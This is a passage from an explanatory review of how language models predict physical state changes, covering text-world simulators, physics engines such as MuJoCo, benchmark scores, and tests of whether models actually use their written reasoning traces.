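Physical prediction includes predicting what stays the same. A model that predicts the soup on the table will heat up whenever someone turns on the stove would fail the unchanged cases. A useful score therefore needs to cover both changed and unchanged cases, just as the test of hidden requirements needed scenes with and without the requirement.

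The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the small model look better than it should, because Wu and colleagues took GPT-4's scores from the version in which it listed only differences. When GPT-4 wrote out the whole state, it got 59.9% of the changed cases right.

### Later models in simulated households

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested later models in five text environments, including one with household tasks and one with science experiments. It counted a prediction as right only if it matched the environment's own text exactly.

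| | Household | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9% | 98.6% |

The low scores without examples are weak evidence that the models predict physical events poorly. GPT-5 scored below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini on the household tasks, then almost doubled its score with three examples. Three examples can show a model the wording of the environment's replies, but they can't teach it much about kitchens.

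The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 40,000 recorded games from each of these two environments. To test whether its predictions stayed reliable over many steps, they had agents carry out whole tasks inside those predictions, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The replayed actions completed 59% of the household tasks on average, compared with 62% when the agents worked in the real environment from the start. Results also held up in new layouts and types of room, so the model hadn't just memorised particular rooms.

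This is good evidence that a language model can learn a transition rule and apply it many times in writing. But the environment's designers made its rules, and its objects behave in a limited number of ways. The same model might still fail to track where Rosa's keys are. It also did worse in a simulated online shop, mostly because it couldn't predict the search results. When the researchers supplied real results at the start, GPT-4o's replayed actions worked almost as often as its actions in the real shop.

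Two papers question whether a predicted state should be scored by how closely its text matches the true one. *MemWM* (2026) reports that models used as text simulators still make systematic errors about facts, rules and changes of state, and that standard next-state scores partly hide them. It gives the model a memory of transition rules and hard-to-predict facts to look up. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a predicted state by whether an agent would make the same decision as in the real environment. A description of Rosa's kitchen could match the true one almost word for word but put the keys in the wrong place, and an agent looking for the keys would then go to the wrong place. But an agent looking only for the basket would act correctly even if the model had wrongly predicted dry shirts, so this measure can also miss physical mistakes.

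Other researchers train models to simulate as part of their reasoning. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) trained agents on written reasoning that includes future states, taken from real interactions with an environment. The agents improved at household tasks and at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) turned scenes from a physics engine into questions with checkable answers. Models trained only on these questions also did better on real Olympiad mechanics problems, which lie outside what Sutton would call the small world of the engine. But Olympiad problems leave out much of the same detail as a simulator, so this doesn't show that the training would help with a real washing machine.

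### Programs that supply the physics

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language models that predict the next state themselves from those that write a program to do it. In the second case, the program applies the transition rule, while the language model sets up the scene and may also interpret the result.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, connected GPT-3 to a physics engine called MuJoCo. One question was which of two baseballs, dropped from the same height, lands first if one is heavier. On its own, GPT-3 chose the heavier ball. With the engine, the procedure was:

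1. A small language model turns the question into code for MuJoCo. "Heavier" becomes a mass of 10 for one ball and 1 for the other.
2. MuJoCo simulates the fall.
3. A program adds the result to the prompt as a hint, such as that both balls take the same time.
4. GPT-3 answers the question.

With five sample questions in the prompt, the hints raised GPT-3's accuracy from 38.2% to 84.2%. Without samples, they raised it from 24.0% to 51.9%, so GPT-3 answered wrongly almost half the time even though the prompt contained the right result. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions reached 99.1% with samples. The set-up was easier than ordinary use would be, because the researchers had trained the small model on 200,000 examples generated from templates for the same kinds of question.

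Ordinary descriptions also leave out details that a physics engine needs. Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues handled this in their 2023 study of red and yellow blocks by translating language into a probabilistic program. Such a program can fill in missing details at random, run the scene many times and count the outcomes.

Suppose someone bumps a table, and a mug near the edge slides four centimetres towards it. The program might draw the mug's starting distance, measured from its centre to the edge, at random between 1 and 10 centimetres. The mug then falls in about a third of the runs. If the language model had interpreted "near" as between 1 and 5 centimetres, the mug would fall in three quarters of them. The physics is the same in both programs, but a textual prior can still influence the prediction through the set-up, for instance if mugs near edges in stories are usually about to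 fall.

Memery, Lapata and Subr (2023), in *SimLM*, asked models to work backwards from an outcome. The model had to choose a height and horizontal speed for throwing a ball so that its third bounce would be within a metre of a point 50 metres away. The model had up to five attempts, and could revise its choice after a simulator reported where the ball bounced.

On flat ground, one attempt gives almost enough information to find the right speed, because the distance to the third bounce from a given height is proportional to the speed. If a throw at 10 metres per second makes its third bounce at 40 metres, a throw at 12.5 will make it at 50. But the old models tested made poor use of the simulator's accurate physics. With two worked examples and feedback from the simulator, Google's PaLM-2 missed by 15 metres on average, compared with 22 metres without feedback. When given no examples, GPT-3.5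 did slightly worse with feedback than without it. In a three-dimensional game of pool, feedback raised PaLM-2's success rate only from 1.4% to 2.0%.

### The errors that remain

Newer models rarely have trouble operating a simulator. In the *PhysMent* experiments, at least 99.9% of each model's commands were valid. Their errors included stopping the simulation too soon, confusing two objects, putting the wrong value into a formula, and giving an intermediate result as the answer. In one scene, a model had to tilt a slope until a block slid, but it read the slope's existing angle and answered after two of its five rounds.

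A program can also run without errors and still simulate the wrong scene. *PhysCodeBench* (2026) tests models on writing physics simulations, and its system for correcting their code acts only when the code fails to run. Suppose a model is simulating a mug falling from a 75 cm kitchen table, and enters the height as 75 in an engine that measures in metres. The mug falls 75 metres and lands at about 38 metres per second instead of 3.8. The program still runs, and the simulated mug conserves energy as it falls. Someone has to compare the set-up with the original description to find the mistake.

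The model may have to write the transition rule as well. In *TESS* (2026), a planning system for household agents, a language model writes one Python function for each type of action. Each function takes the current objects and their relations and returns the updated ones. Calling the model at every step instead would be slower and risk a new error each time. If the function for carrying a basket doesn't move the basket's contents, it will leave Rosa's keys behind every time, but a programmer can find this error in the code and fix it once.

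Simulator output is also hard to interpret because there is so much of it. An engine that takes 200 steps a second generates 12,000 coordinates when it simulates ten objects moving in three dimensions for two seconds. Memery and Subr addressed this with small programs that detect events such as a bounce or a collision. A language model proposes versions of each detector, and an evolutionary search keeps those that give similar descriptions to similar motions. The detectors then turn the coordinates into a short list of labelled events.

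One study tested Qwen models on physical puzzles, allowing up to ten attempts at each. When one 27-billion-parameter model received lists of events from its earlier attempts instead of images, its success rate rose from 49% to 86% at pool, from 45% to 56% on puzzles about removing objects so that a ball falls, and from 13% to 22% on puzzles about placing a ball so that two other objects touch. The gain at pool suggests that reading the simulation had been a major obstacle there. The model still failed most of the ball-placing puzzles even with a clearer record, so it probably also had trouble working out what to try next.

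The summaries can introduce their own errors. Some detectors triggered at the wrong time or place, and some candidates registered a gap between recorded frames as a sudden change in speed. If a summary omits a collision, the effect is the same as a missing fact in Rosa's trace, even if the simulation was right.

### Whether the working produces the answer

A correct trace doesn't prove that the model used it. The model might have computed the answer in its activations and written a plausible trace as well. To test this, a researcher could change "keys in machine" to "keys on bed" partway through Rosa's trace and let the model continue. If it answers that the keys are on the bed, the answer depends on the trace. If it still answers that they are in the machine, it may not have used the trace, or may have corrected the error using the story.

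Models that wrote out the steps did much better on long finite-state machine sequences, which is evidence that the written steps often matter. The extra text also lets the network run more times before it answers, which could help somewhat regardless of what the text contains. But a record of the current state is clearly useful when a model has to follow a long series of changes, whereas the model may be able to answer a question about one dropped mug without writing out any steps.

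Liu and colleagues ran something close to the editing test by putting false simulation results into GPT-3's prompt. Accuracy with sample questions fell from 84.2% to 39.6%, so the false results clearly affected the answers. They didn't fully determine them, because a model that always followed the false results would have scored close to zero. The researchers supplied these results, and a model may treat its own working differently. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o stories told backwards, adding the chain of causes it had written itself made little difference to its answers.

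*PhysMent* measured what share of the numbers in a model's reasoning came from the simulator. The share was 51% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for GLM-5, yet DeepSeek-R1 answered slightly more questions correctly (48.5% against 45.2%). The researchers infer that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on prior knowledge. Some of its other numbers may have been sound calculations from the simulator's output, but running a simulation evidently doesn't guarantee that a model bases its answer on it.

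The clearest recent evidence that models can ignore their own intermediate steps comes from models that generate images of intermediate states as they reason. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) tested such models by disturbing the images, and found that the answers mostly didn't depend on them. The paper attributes this to training that rewards the right text, which a model can learn to produce without using its images. Its remedy is to compare the model's predictions with and without the images, and train the model to use them. Written states might need similar training, because a reward for the right final answer is the same whether the model used the steps it wrote or guessed an answer it could have reached without them.
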